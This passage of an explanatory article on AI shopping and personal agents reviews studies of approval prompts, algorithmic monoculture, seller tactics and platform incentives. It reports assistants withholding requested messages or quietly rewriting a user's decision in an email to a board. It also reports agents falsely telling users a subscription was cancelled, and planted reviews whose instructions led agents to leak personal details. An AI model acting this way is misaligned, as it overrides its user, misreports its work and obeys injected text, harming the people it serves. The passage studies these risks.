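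Across three versions of the story, GPT-5.5 wrote the requested message in all 45 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Claude seldom refused outright. It usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider, and didn't write the message in the meantime. Claude held back because of the earlier conversation. When Yang sent the same requests with no history, the five models tested, including Claude, wrote all 130 messages.

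In a second scenario, the model helped a founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The model simply wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. It withheld the email in 45, and in 36 it wrote one that announced something else, such as a pause or a delay. GPT-5.4, used in place of GPT-5.5, changed the decision in the email in 13 of its 15 runs.

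These results are hard to reconcile with rules that require a model to voice its concerns and then respect the user's decision. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Yang built the scenarios to create a conflict, and the simulated users never explained their change of mind. A thoughtful colleague might also question an executive who reversed a decision without explanation, but would be in serious trouble for quietly writing to the board that the flotation was merely on hold.

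The models could hold back their opinions when they had a suitable place to give them. When the simulated executive asked whether there was anything else to consider, the models gave a view based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 replies. This included every reply from GPT-5.5, which had written all its messages without resisting. So an assistant can do what its user wants now while remembering what the user used to want and mentioning it when asked.

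### Whether people read what they approve

In theory, a confirmation prompt protects people from this, because a user who sees the wrong letter can refuse to send it. Yang tested that with 360 people in the United States. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to others. Later, a major backer withdrew money, and every participant chose to pull out and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. All the assistant's replies were scripted, so Yang could vary them.

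For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. The full text appeared on the screen, and participants could send it, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five sent it. When asked afterwards what they wanted in the end, 11 of those 45 still said cancellation, so they had approved a letter that didn't do what they wanted.

The other 34 said they now wanted a suspension. The letter can't explain all of these changes of mind, because people wavered in every group. Among those who got exactly the letter they had requested, 43% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70% of those who got the altered one. The altered letter probably moved about a quarter of the group, and most of them didn't feel pushed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated this assistant 2.6 for questioning their decision, almost the same as they rated the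 one that simply obeyed.

The money was imaginary, participants earned $3 for taking part, and they couldn't edit the letter themselves. People would surely read more carefully with $10,000 of their own at stake, though they might pay less attention by their thirtieth approval of the week.

People also overlook things they personally care about. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 people for real information about themselves, including some they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An agent then spoke for each of them in a staged group chat about work or a family trip. When the agent had access to everything, it revealed at least one private item. Among people who had to approve every message before it went out, 62% noticed, while the other 38% approved messages containing something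 they had marked as private shortly before.

Fewer prompts may work better. When the agent asked for approval only if it detected a likely leak, 68% noticed, and when it never asked, 58% did. These groups appear to have had about fifty people each, so the gap between 62% and 68% is about three people and could easily be due to chance. A firmer finding is that people who got occasional prompts felt more in control than those who approved everything, even though they formally had less control. That is encouraging if the prompts come at the right moments. The detector rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about one leak in six, and users who learn to rely on it may stop looking for the leaks it misses.

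None of these figures measures how often people read prompts in daily life, but older software offers a rough guide. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screens on which Android phones listed what a new app could access, and found that 17% of participants paid attention to them. More people probably read an agent's prompt, since it is more specific and concerns a purchase they have just asked for, but it also interrupts something they want to finish.

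Prompts can also stop people from doing what they meant to do. In another of Yang's groups, the assistant first asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view or go ahead. In that group 61% sent a cancellation letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant just wrote it. Some of the people who didn't send a letter had changed their minds, and may have been glad of the pause. But if "Are you sure?" had the same effect on the gym members, more than 200 of the 950 who had firmly decided to leave would still be paying. Companies that sell subscriptions have known for years that such questions reduce cancellations, which is a reason to look closely at who writes them.

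Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any important departure from the user's request outside the letter, and get explicit approval for it. This would alert the user to a changed decision if the assistant recognised the change as important. It would help less in the Leeds hotel case, where the agent followed instructions but never showed the user the rooms it had ruled out.

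## Whether agents make people's choices more alike

When an agent asks a user to confirm a hotel booking, the prompt covers only that booking. Even a user who reads it carefully can't see that thousands of other people's agents are proposing the same hotel, so people's choices may converge although each person approved their own.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same variety. Monoculture is one reason choices become correlated, and it can do harm even when the algorithm works well.

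### A better average that leaves some people out

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two coffees they have never tried. Coffee X suits 600 of them and coffee Y suits the other 400. People can't tell much from the packets, so each person has only a 55% chance of picking the right coffee. On average, 330 of the people X suits buy it, as do 180 of the people Y suits, so X gets 51% of sales. In total, 550 people buy the coffee that suits them.

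Now suppose they all use an agent that always buys X because X suits most people. This is the right choice for 600 people, so the average result improves. But X now has 100% of sales, and all 400 people who would prefer Y get the wrong coffee, including 220 who would have found the right one alone. Both groups went wrong equally often when they chose for themselves, but now every mistake falls on people who prefer Y. Somebody with unusual tastes in coffee, shoes and holidays could lose out every time.

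This can happen even when the agent is loyal and well made. If its information about a user points to the right coffee less than 60% of the time, its best guess for that user is still X, whatever the information suggests. But an agent that could identify each person's taste 70% of the time would satisfy 700 people, and X's share would fall to 54%. The effect of a shared agent therefore depends heavily on how well it knows each user.

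Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make even the average result worse, although it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

In an invented example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm's recruiter ranks her first half the time, and otherwise second or third with equal chances. An algorithm ranks her first 56% of the time. If both firms rely on their recruiters, one of them hires her 81% of the time. If both use the algorithm, that falls to 78%, because when the algorithm's first choice is wrong, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas a second recruiter would have judged the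 remaining candidates afresh. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if both had relied on their recruiters.

This result requires scarcity, as in hiring, where a good candidate can take only one job. Most shopping is different because many people can buy the same product, so the larger worry there is that a standard choice won't suit someone with unusual tastes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also puts an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose from monoculture, which it concludes "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". That is reassuring about the total, but in the coffee example the total rose even though 400 people got the wrong coffee.

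### Films, books and Facebook pages

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on personal choices. It distinguishes two things that an agent could reduce. Distinctiveness is how far a person's choices differ from what most people choose, and choice diversity is how wide a range that person's choices cover. For example, someone who listens only to Bulgarian choirs makes distinctive choices but not diverse ones.

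Study 1 used 110,000 decisions to follow a Facebook page, made by 1,000 American users of a research app that ran from 2007 to 2012. The researchers paired pages that a user already followed, such as Beyoncé and Grilling Out, and asked GPT-4o which the user should follow next. The generic agent had no information about the user. The personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their status updates. Each agent chose from 50 pairs per user, and both gave a usable answer for 42,003 pairs. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

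Study 2 compared GPT-5-mini's choices with people's. First, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, then did the same for books and podcasts, from catalogues of 150 each, making 12,097 choices in total. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues, with either no information about the person or a 20-line profile based on their ChatGPT history.

The table gives the effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The two studies calculate *d* differently, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

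| Measure | Study 1: generic agent against random draw | Study 1: personalised agent against random draw | Study 2: generic agent against people | Study 2: personalised agent against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 (no clear difference) |
| "Psychological" range | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The range of topics measures how evenly someone's choices spread across categories such as comedy and drama. In Study 1, "psychological" range measures how much the typical follower's personality differs from page to page. Study 2 uses the term rather loosely, for how much the descriptions of the chosen items differ in meaning.

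Both studies found that generic agents favour popular things and that personalised agents choose from a narrower range than generic ones. Their results differ on whether personalised agents make people's choices more alike. These agents slightly reduced distinctiveness in Study 1 but raised it well above the human level in Study 2.

### A random draw in place of a person

The disagreement may come partly from Study 1's use of random choice as a comparison. A random pick between Beyoncé and Grilling Out doesn't favour the more famous page, but the user might. If people also tend to choose the more popular of two things they like, the comparison overstates the harm done by the agent. Matz and colleagues say the random draw isn't meant to reconstruct how people decide.

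Study 2 included both a random draw and people's real choices, so it can show how much the choice of comparison matters. Compared with the random draw, its personalised agent would also have seemed to make people more alike (*d* = 0.24) and to narrow their range of topics (0.43). But people themselves chose more popular items than the random draw did (0.98). Compared with people's real choices, the agent's choices were more distinctive and covered about the same range of topics.

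Study 2 drew at random from a whole catalogue, including films the person would never watch, whereas Study 1 drew only from pages the user had chosen to follow, so its draw already reflected some of the user's liking for popular pages. Any remaining preference for the more popular of two liked pages is probably well below 0.98, but even a slight one would be enough to account for the personalised agent's 0.08, and perhaps for the generic agent's 0.21. Study 1 therefore probably overstates the loss. The case against generic agents doesn't depend on Study 1, since Study 2 found a far larger drop in distinctiveness when it compared these agents with real people.

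The gain from personalised agents should also be interpreted with care, because these studies treat less popular choices as more distinctive. Edith Piaf, with 69 followers in the Facebook data, counts as much more distinctive than Eminem, with 12,353. If an agent recommended the same obscure documentary to everybody, each person would score as highly distinctive even though their choices were identical. The scores can't rule this out because they don't measure how much people's lists overlap.

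Participants who made rarer choices themselves were mostly no more likely than others to get rare choices from their agents. The main exception was an agent that had seen the person's own choices of films, books or podcasts, especially when it chose everything at once. An agent can therefore make its users' choices more distinctive on average while giving cult films to people who wanted popular ones.

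### One purchase at a time

The agents in the table chose a whole list at once, but real personal agents mostly choose as needs arise, such as one film on Friday and another the week after. When Matz and colleagues had agents pick one item at a time, the range of topics usually fell.

The fall was steepest for an agent that relied on the person's previous choices in the same category. Its range of topics was about as wide as the person's own when it picked everything at once, but about 1.4 standard deviations narrower when it picked one item at a time. This agent added each new pick to its record of the person's taste, so a third thriller counted in favour of a fourth. That can't be the whole explanation, because a generic agent without this record also narrowed when it picked one item at a time. Probably an agent writing a full list balances it, while an agent asked for one film at a time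 picks the most obvious one left.

The effect on distinctiveness was less consistent. When the agents picked one item at a time, the generic agent and the agent with only a general profile chose slightly more popular items, but the choices of the agent that used only past choices became more distinctive. The finding that agents narrow each person's range is therefore firmer. It is also more worrying when an agent shops for someone for years and learns from its own purchases.

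Stored memories similarly affect which news sources models cite. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, with the same search results but different short memories about the user. Across 3,000 trials, a memory that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations towards right-leaning sources and increased citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. Personalisation in this case makes users less alike, but it does so by giving each of them more of what they already trust.

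### Eight products and one model update

When agents shop, they also encounter prices, reviews and sellers who want the sale. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, used a mock online shop to test what agents buy on their own. In each trial, an agent chose one of eight products of the same kind, such as office lamps. The researchers repeated each purchase many times and shuffled the products' positions on the page, so that no product would be chosen most often just because of its position.

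In tests that began in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. The most popular products differed between models. The task caused some of this concentration, because the instructions asked for something that would suit a typical person and gave no personal preferences. The experiment had no human shoppers, so it doesn't establish that people would have spread their purchases more widely.

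A product's position affected how often agents chose it, even though the product itself hadn't changed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 43%. A shop that awards such a badge could therefore send many people's agents to the same item.

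During the research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one, and Besbes and colleagues repeated the purchases with the same products, prices and reviews. The most frequently chosen brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share.

If ten million people used agents on that model, the maker of the watch could lose a large part of its sales overnight, even though it had done nothing wrong and nobody at Google intended it. People's tastes usually change at different times, so a manufacturer can see the trend coming, but a model update changes what all its agents favour at once. The agents' shared preference may also be temporary, so the product they all buy in March may not be the one they buy in April.

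### Sellers who write for the agent

Sellers can also influence an agent's choices themselves, without waiting for an update. Besbes and colleagues picked one product in each category and had an AI system rewrite its description to appeal to the buying agent, using only true features. On average, this raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most of the gain came from a minority of the rewrites. Three-quarters made no clear difference, while one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

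A description that works on one model may have little effect on another. A new desk mat title that put size and material first gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was buying, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and an uncertain 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller rewrote its listing in each test. If all eight had done so, much of the gain would probably have cancelled out.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such wording is worth in money. They took pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines, added one sentence to the description of one product, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. When prices were equal, six of the sentences each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time, so they looked equally powerful. But a price rise of only 1.6% cancelled the effect of the weakest of the six, while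 the strongest required a rise of 21.4%.

Some of the sentences claimed that the product was popular, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers". If agents respond to such claims, they will tend to send more buyers to products that already sell well or to sellers who exaggerate. This audit mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer agents may be harder to sway. Sellers evidently think trying to influence agents is worthwhile, since *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) reports that retailers already change their websites to become more visible in AI recommendations.

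### Newer models and the same five drills

The shopping agents of August 2025 have since been replaced. Besbes and colleagues later reran their test on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and found the same general pattern. Purchases were at risk of concentrating on a few sellers, models differed in what they chose most often, and sellers could gain by rewriting product descriptions. Newer models have replaced those too, so the pattern is a better guide to present agents than the percentages.

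In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent group of six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model 40 times for up to five brands in each of five categories. For cordless drills, all 240 lists contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, and none contained Craftsman or Black+Decker. No list for hiking jackets included L.L.Bean, and none for coffee makers included Philips.

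These models came from three rival companies, so a user who switched from one to another would have got the same five drills. The finding that models have different favourites came from a different task, in which they picked one product from eight listings instead of naming brands from memory. Models may well share a shortlist and still disagree about what to buy from it. Malthouse and colleagues switched off web search, and an agent that can look through a shop's stock might find a Craftsman drill.

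Forecasting is a stricter test of whether different models think alike, because forecasts turn out right or wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Adding copies of the same model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten such agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Both tests used older or smaller models, and similar forecasts do not necessarily mean similar purchases. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) nevertheless expect agents' demand to be more uniform than people's, partly because developers train their models on overlapping data in similar ways.

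### People follow the crowd too

Defenders of agents can reply that people's choices were never as varied as this discussion implies. People buy bestsellers, watch what their friends watch and click on the first few search results. Participants in Matz and colleagues' study strongly favoured popular titles when they chose for themselves. An agent that buys a bestseller may be buying what its user would have bought anyway.

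The lack of human comparisons weakens much of the evidence that AI models give similar answers. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" after many language models responded alike to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the best-known example by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but nobody had asked a group of people the same question, and many of them might also have said "river". Some of the measured similarity also arose because all the answers responded to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues still found more similarity than this could explain, so they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

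The reply is weaker for generic agents, whose choices in Study 2 were much more popular than the same people's own choices. It also assumes that agents and people concentrate on the same options, and the drill results cast doubt on that. Malthouse and colleagues had no human shoppers either, but Craftsman and Black+Decker are such large brands that some of 240 people would surely have named one of them. They also found little link between how well known a brand was and how prominently the models recommended it. Disney's cruises were almost absent from the recommendations, for instance, while the less well-known Viking did well. How often people searched for a brand was a better predictor of its prominence.

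Search rankings also leave people more freedom than an agent does. In Study 2, some participants saw the catalogue in random order, while others saw the titles ChatGPT rated most appealing first. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. These participants were choosing films and had time to browse, but people looking for a plumber at midnight probably take the first result. Even they can scroll down to see others, which isn't possible when an agent returns only one option.

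### Getting the variety back

If agents choose alike because they have too little information about their users, giving them more should make their choices more varied. Malthouse and colleagues tried requests that described a person and a purpose, such as someone who watches tutorials and spends the weekend building things. Craftsman then appeared in 35.4% of lists, up from none. L.L.Bean rose only to 5.4%, even though one request came from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable, practical jacket for school trips. When the requests used phrases from the brands' own marketing, which few shoppers would know to use, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. The models could therefore recommend both brands, but rarely did so for the people the brands were meant to suit.

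Asking models directly for variety also has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' metaphors more varied, without retraining. A similar prompt could make an agent more adventurous, but adventurous purchases carry more risk than varied metaphors.

In the coffee example, if the agent bought X for a random 60% of people and Y for the rest, Y would get its fair share of sales. But only 520 people would get the right coffee, 80 fewer than when everybody got X. It would be better for the agent to buy everyone X the first time and ask how they liked it. If the 400 people it didn't suit said so, the agent could switch them to Y, and everyone would have the right coffee from the second packet on. This relies on people noticing that X doesn't suit them, and someone who finds X drinkable and has never tasted Y won't complain.

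*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) supports this with a simulation of a community of researchers who take advice from AI. Giving everyone the same kind of advice reduced the variety of their approaches in every condition, while advice that took account of each researcher's situation preserved it. Adding randomness to the general advice helped it stay useful when more researchers relied on it. However, simulated researchers follow advice more consistently than real people do, and variety benefits a scientific community in ways that it doesn't benefit people choosing coffee.

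Matz and colleagues' experiment includes the most relevant test of a fix, although they don't present it as one. One agent had a general profile of the person and a list of their past choices, and picked all its items together. Its selections covered about as wide a range as people's own on both measures, and were more distinctive. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because the researchers had removed the titles the person had already picked, which probably included many popular ones. When the same agent picked one item at a time, its selections covered a much narrower range than people's own. A personal agent might therefore do better to plan a month of films or dinners at once when the user can wait.

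Users can also supply variety themselves. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), some people who kept their agents' output fresh said they gave the agents things they had read and written, and stepped in when the output became repetitive. The interviews can't establish that these habits kept the output fresh. The habits also take attention, which many people wanted an agent to save.

Developers could deliberately make their agents differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, there are many equally accurate models that give different answers about the same person. In the coffee example, two agents could each be right for 600 people but wrong for different people. Someone whose first agent kept getting it wrong might then do better with the other. But rival companies have little reason to coordinate so that their agents make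 different mistakes, and the five drills suggest that this doesn't happen without coordination.

Matz and colleagues propose "exploration dials" that would let users set how adventurous their agent is, but they haven't tested them. One setting is unlikely to suit everybody. In *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026), the effect of a more exploratory film recommender on variety depended on people's age and their experience with AI recommendations. Most users would probably keep the operator's default, so it would still determine how varied their choices were. Operators would have a reason to set it low, because people notice and return adventurous purchases they dislike, but rarely notice when an agent passes over something they would have liked.

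## Whose interests agents serve when they choose

Suppose the agent in the Leeds booking recommends the room at £118 over the one at £112, although the user is certain to travel and doesn't need free cancellation. The more expensive hotel may pay the agent's owner a commission. Its listing may contain a fake review with instructions for AI agents to book it. Or, without any interference, the agent may have read an email about the user's pension and assumed they don't mind paying more. The user loses £6 in every case and can't tell which happened. The causes need different remedies, since a ban on commissions wouldn't stop fake reviews, and a filter for fake reviews wouldn't stop the agent from making assumptions based on the pension email.

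### What the owner earns from a sale

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta has told investors it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. It would also earn income from subscriptions for heavier use or a more advanced model. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of more than $200. K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, quotes Zuckerberg as telling analysts that Meta would start earning from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products, partly because agents cost so much to run.

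Which sellers pay the fee probably matters more than how large it is. If every hotel paid 5%, Meta would earn £5.90 on the £118 room and £5.60 on the £112 room, and the extra 30p would be a weak reason to risk annoying a user. If a chain had agreed to pay and a guesthouse hadn't, the difference would be £5.90. A fee on sales also gives an agent's owner a reason to prefer any sale to none, since the owner earns nothing when the agent suggests borrowing a neighbour's drill instead of buying one.

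Zuckerberg's forecast that Muse will earn more per user than Meta's other apps is ambitious, because those apps already bring in "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user. Sales fees alone might not match that. If the target were $300 and the fee 3%, both of which are guesses, a user would have to make fifty $200 purchases through Muse every year. Meta may therefore be tempted to raise the fee, charge sellers for better treatment or encourage people to buy more.

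Partner deals can also affect what an agent finds. On 22 September Expedia announced that Muse would soon be able to show American travellers its hotels, with rates, availability and cancellation terms. According to The Hotel Blueprint's *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026), trade reports describe customers paying inside Muse while Expedia remains the "merchant of record", which usually means the company responsible for billing and refunds. This arrangement doesn't show whether Expedia's usual commission terms apply. The next day Expedia's shares fell 7.7%, Airbnb's 7.6% and Booking Holdings' 5.1%, although only Expedia had a deal. In The Hotel Blueprint's view, investors read more into the deal than its terms support. But even a deal with no commission could shift bookings, because an agent with easy access to Expedia's rooms has less reason to look for a guesthouse that isn't listed there.

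Advertising brought Meta $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Muse carries no ads, and Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from its ad systems. For its chatbot, Meta AI, however, the company announced in October 2025 that people's chats would influence the ads they saw. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the chatbot.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement, makes no promise about how Muse ranks sellers. The promise about conversations wouldn't stop Meta from steering users, because it wouldn't need advertising data to favour sellers who pay a fee. None of this shows that Muse favours them, but Meta will soon have a reason to make it do so.

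### Forms, fake reviews and countdown clocks

Shops and booking sites can pressure an agent that they don't own. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested which kinds of pressure work on 17 open-weight models. Each model acted for a simulated user on a simulated website, with tasks such as booking a flight, reserving a table or applying for a flat. It had six options and clear instructions, including to choose the cheapest one that met the user's requirements. It also had twelve of the user's personal details, including a passport number and a health condition.

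To succeed, the agent had to place the order the user would have placed, share nothing the service didn't need, ask before sharing certain details, stay within its spending authority and report truthfully. Liu ran each situation once without pressure and then again with one thing changed, so that any difference in the results came from that change.

| What the website did | Change in success rate | Effect on the agents |
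|---|---|---|
| Added two unnecessary "recommended" fields to the form | −14 points | The share of bookings that leaked an unneeded detail rose from 2.4% to 58% |
| Planted a review with instructions for AI agents | −8 points | When the review asked for personal details, at least one reached the seller in 41% of cases, up from 0.7% |
| Put a countdown and a scarcity warning on a dearer option | −1 point | The share choosing that option rose from 11% to 14% |
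| Moved the dearer option to the top and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" | 0 points | The share choosing it rose from 11% to 12% |
| Ticked an optional extra in advance | 0 points | Some users got extras they didn't want, but fewer missed extras they did want |

The agents were much better at ignoring sales tactics than at protecting information. In about a quarter of the bookings with the longer form, they sent a sensitive detail, such as a Social Security number or income. A person typing in a passport number has a moment to wonder why a restaurant wants it, whereas an agent already has the number and can fill in the field at once.

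The weak effect of the sponsored label seems to conflict with the experiment by Besbes and colleagues, in which an "Overall Pick" badge strongly influenced what an agent bought. Their agents had no personal preferences to follow, while Liu's had a rule that settled the choice. Liu suggests this rule as one possible explanation but didn't test it. If the explanation is right, a badge has most influence when the user's request has several good answers, as it did with the two rooms in Leeds.

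A clear instruction also made a difference when agents tried to cancel a subscription and the company offered a discount or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted 168 times, and agents running on three of the 17 models accounted for nearly all of these cases. In 184 of the 440 attempts that failed to cancel, the agent told the user that it had succeeded, so the user would have gone on paying.

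Even in the unaltered tests, which put no pressure on the agents, about a third of bookings were for the wrong option, such as a cheap one that the user's stored requirements ruled out or an upgrade nobody had requested. Overall success ranged from 2% for the weakest model to 82% for the strongest, while a simple program written for the test scored 100%. The more successful models generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, so an agent can follow its user's wishes more closely without taking more of their attention.

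These results probably overstate how badly leading commercial agents would do. Liu tested only open-weight models, many of them small, and switched off extended reasoning in the models that offered it. However, the simulated websites were simpler than real ones, and real sellers can keep adjusting their tactics until one works.

### How a shop and its sellers can exploit an agent without agreeing to

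Tactics can also reinforce each other when different companies use them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates six sellers, a shopping platform that ranks their products, and an AI agent that buys one. Collusion between the platform and the sellers is "vertical" because they do different jobs, unlike rival sellers who secretly fix prices ("horizontal" collusion). It is "tacit" because the platform and the sellers never communicate.

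The agent in the simulation is a formula that scores each product on quality and price, then adds bonuses for things that shouldn't matter, such as its place on the page. On quality and price alone, the best product scores only 0.054 more than the worst, which makes it about 6% more likely to be chosen. A product in first place scores 1.30 more than it would in fifth, which makes it 3.7 times as likely to be chosen. The worst product in first place is therefore about three and a half times as likely to be chosen as the best product in fifth.

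The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has earned them money. The platform can rank products by quality, by how much sellers pay for prominence, or by a mixture of the two. It collects payment only from the seller who makes the sale. When it tries ranking by payment, sellers who pay get the top places and the agent tends to buy from them. The platform then earns more, so it ranks that way more often.

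Sellers then find that paying for a high place wins sales. They also learn to write descriptions that appeal to the agent, and these work better near the top of the page. As more sellers pay, ranking by payment becomes more profitable for the platform. The platform and the sellers make each other's strategies more rewarding without coordinating or needing to know that the agent is biased.

The simulation measures the buyer's gain as the product's quality minus its price. That gain fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because better sellers made more profit on each sale and could spend more on their descriptions, while the platform still ranked by quality. These effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, but the loss was 37.1% when both sides learned together.

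The platform therefore has more power than the sellers to prevent the harm. In a further test, the sellers' tactics still helped buyers when payment counted for two-thirds of the ranking, and did great harm only when payment alone determined the ranking. Such a sharp threshold may well come from the simulation's settings. Buyers could only partly protect themselves, and lost 15.1% even when they overrode half of the agent's choices.

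Competition authorities would find this hard to prosecute, since collusion cases usually depend on evidence that companies coordinated. How often it happens depends on how strongly real agents favour the top of the page. The simulation based its large bonus for top position on measurements of models from 2025 and earlier. In Liu's tests, moving a more expensive product to the top hardly changed how often agents chose it, though the "Sponsored" label may have counted against it. When a version of the simulated agent judged only quality and price, the extra harm from the two sides learning together almost disappeared. The danger is therefore probably greatest for vague requests, and may shrink as models improve.

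### Two emails about money

An agent can serve its user badly even if no company has tried to influence it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to private information about invented users and asked them to recommend five options from a list of 200. The lists covered flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science. The 32 users were all called Alex but differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Requests such as "I have a meeting in Chicago" revealed none of this.

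The financial information had by far the largest effect. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where the results were reliable. For some of the models, the table shows the difference in average recommended price between users with high net worth and users in financial trouble.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
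|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid results |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

For these figures, the models could look up the user's details with a profile tool. When they had to work from the user's inbox instead, the gap for flights was about a third as large on average, and it disappeared when they could read only the subject lines. Reading more emails sometimes made the gap smaller. With Claude Opus 4.8, it was $248 after two emails and $59 after the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern. When limited to two emails, it opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials. When it could read more, the other emails probably weakened the influence of the financial ones.

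A price gap between wealthy and poorer users can be reasonable, since a human travel agent would also guess that a wealthy customer might want a direct flight and a poorer one might want to see the cheap flights first. But compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, one with private information recommended insurance plans that cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and only $14 less for poorer users. The $14 drop is small enough to be due to chance.

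The clearest test was a request for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer users, although the cheapest flight on the list cost $91. Users were rarely told that the models had weighed price against anything else. In one example, three emails about finance were enough for an agent to recommend a $601 business-class seat to someone who had asked for the most affordable fare.

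That result is worse than most. With the same instruction, the gap was $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21 for GPT-5, so it nearly disappeared even for the model with the largest gap overall. Setting a maximum price brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A wealthy user who knows about the problem can therefore largely avoid it by setting a price limit.

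Hiding information from the agent works only if it is the right information. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the financial part of the profile, the gaps for flights nearly vanished. Blocking the user's job instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial details that remained. In a real inbox, signs of wealth are scattered across pension letters, school fee bills and friends' messages about skiing, so a user can hardly block them all.

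Switching agents might not help much either, because models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba gave their most expensive recommendations to largely the same users. The choices were correlated without any commercial motive, but airlines and insurers would still gain from them. The experiment had no real users, divided people only into rich and poor, and left out long-term memory. Years of memory might show that a user is rich but careful with money, or might only strengthen a model's inference that she is rich.

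### The same broken bicycle at $38 and $65

When two people's agents negotiate, one person can lose out because the other's agent uses a better model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran for its staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each got a budget of $100 and an agent that wrote listings, haggled and closed deals on the office Slack without checking with anyone.

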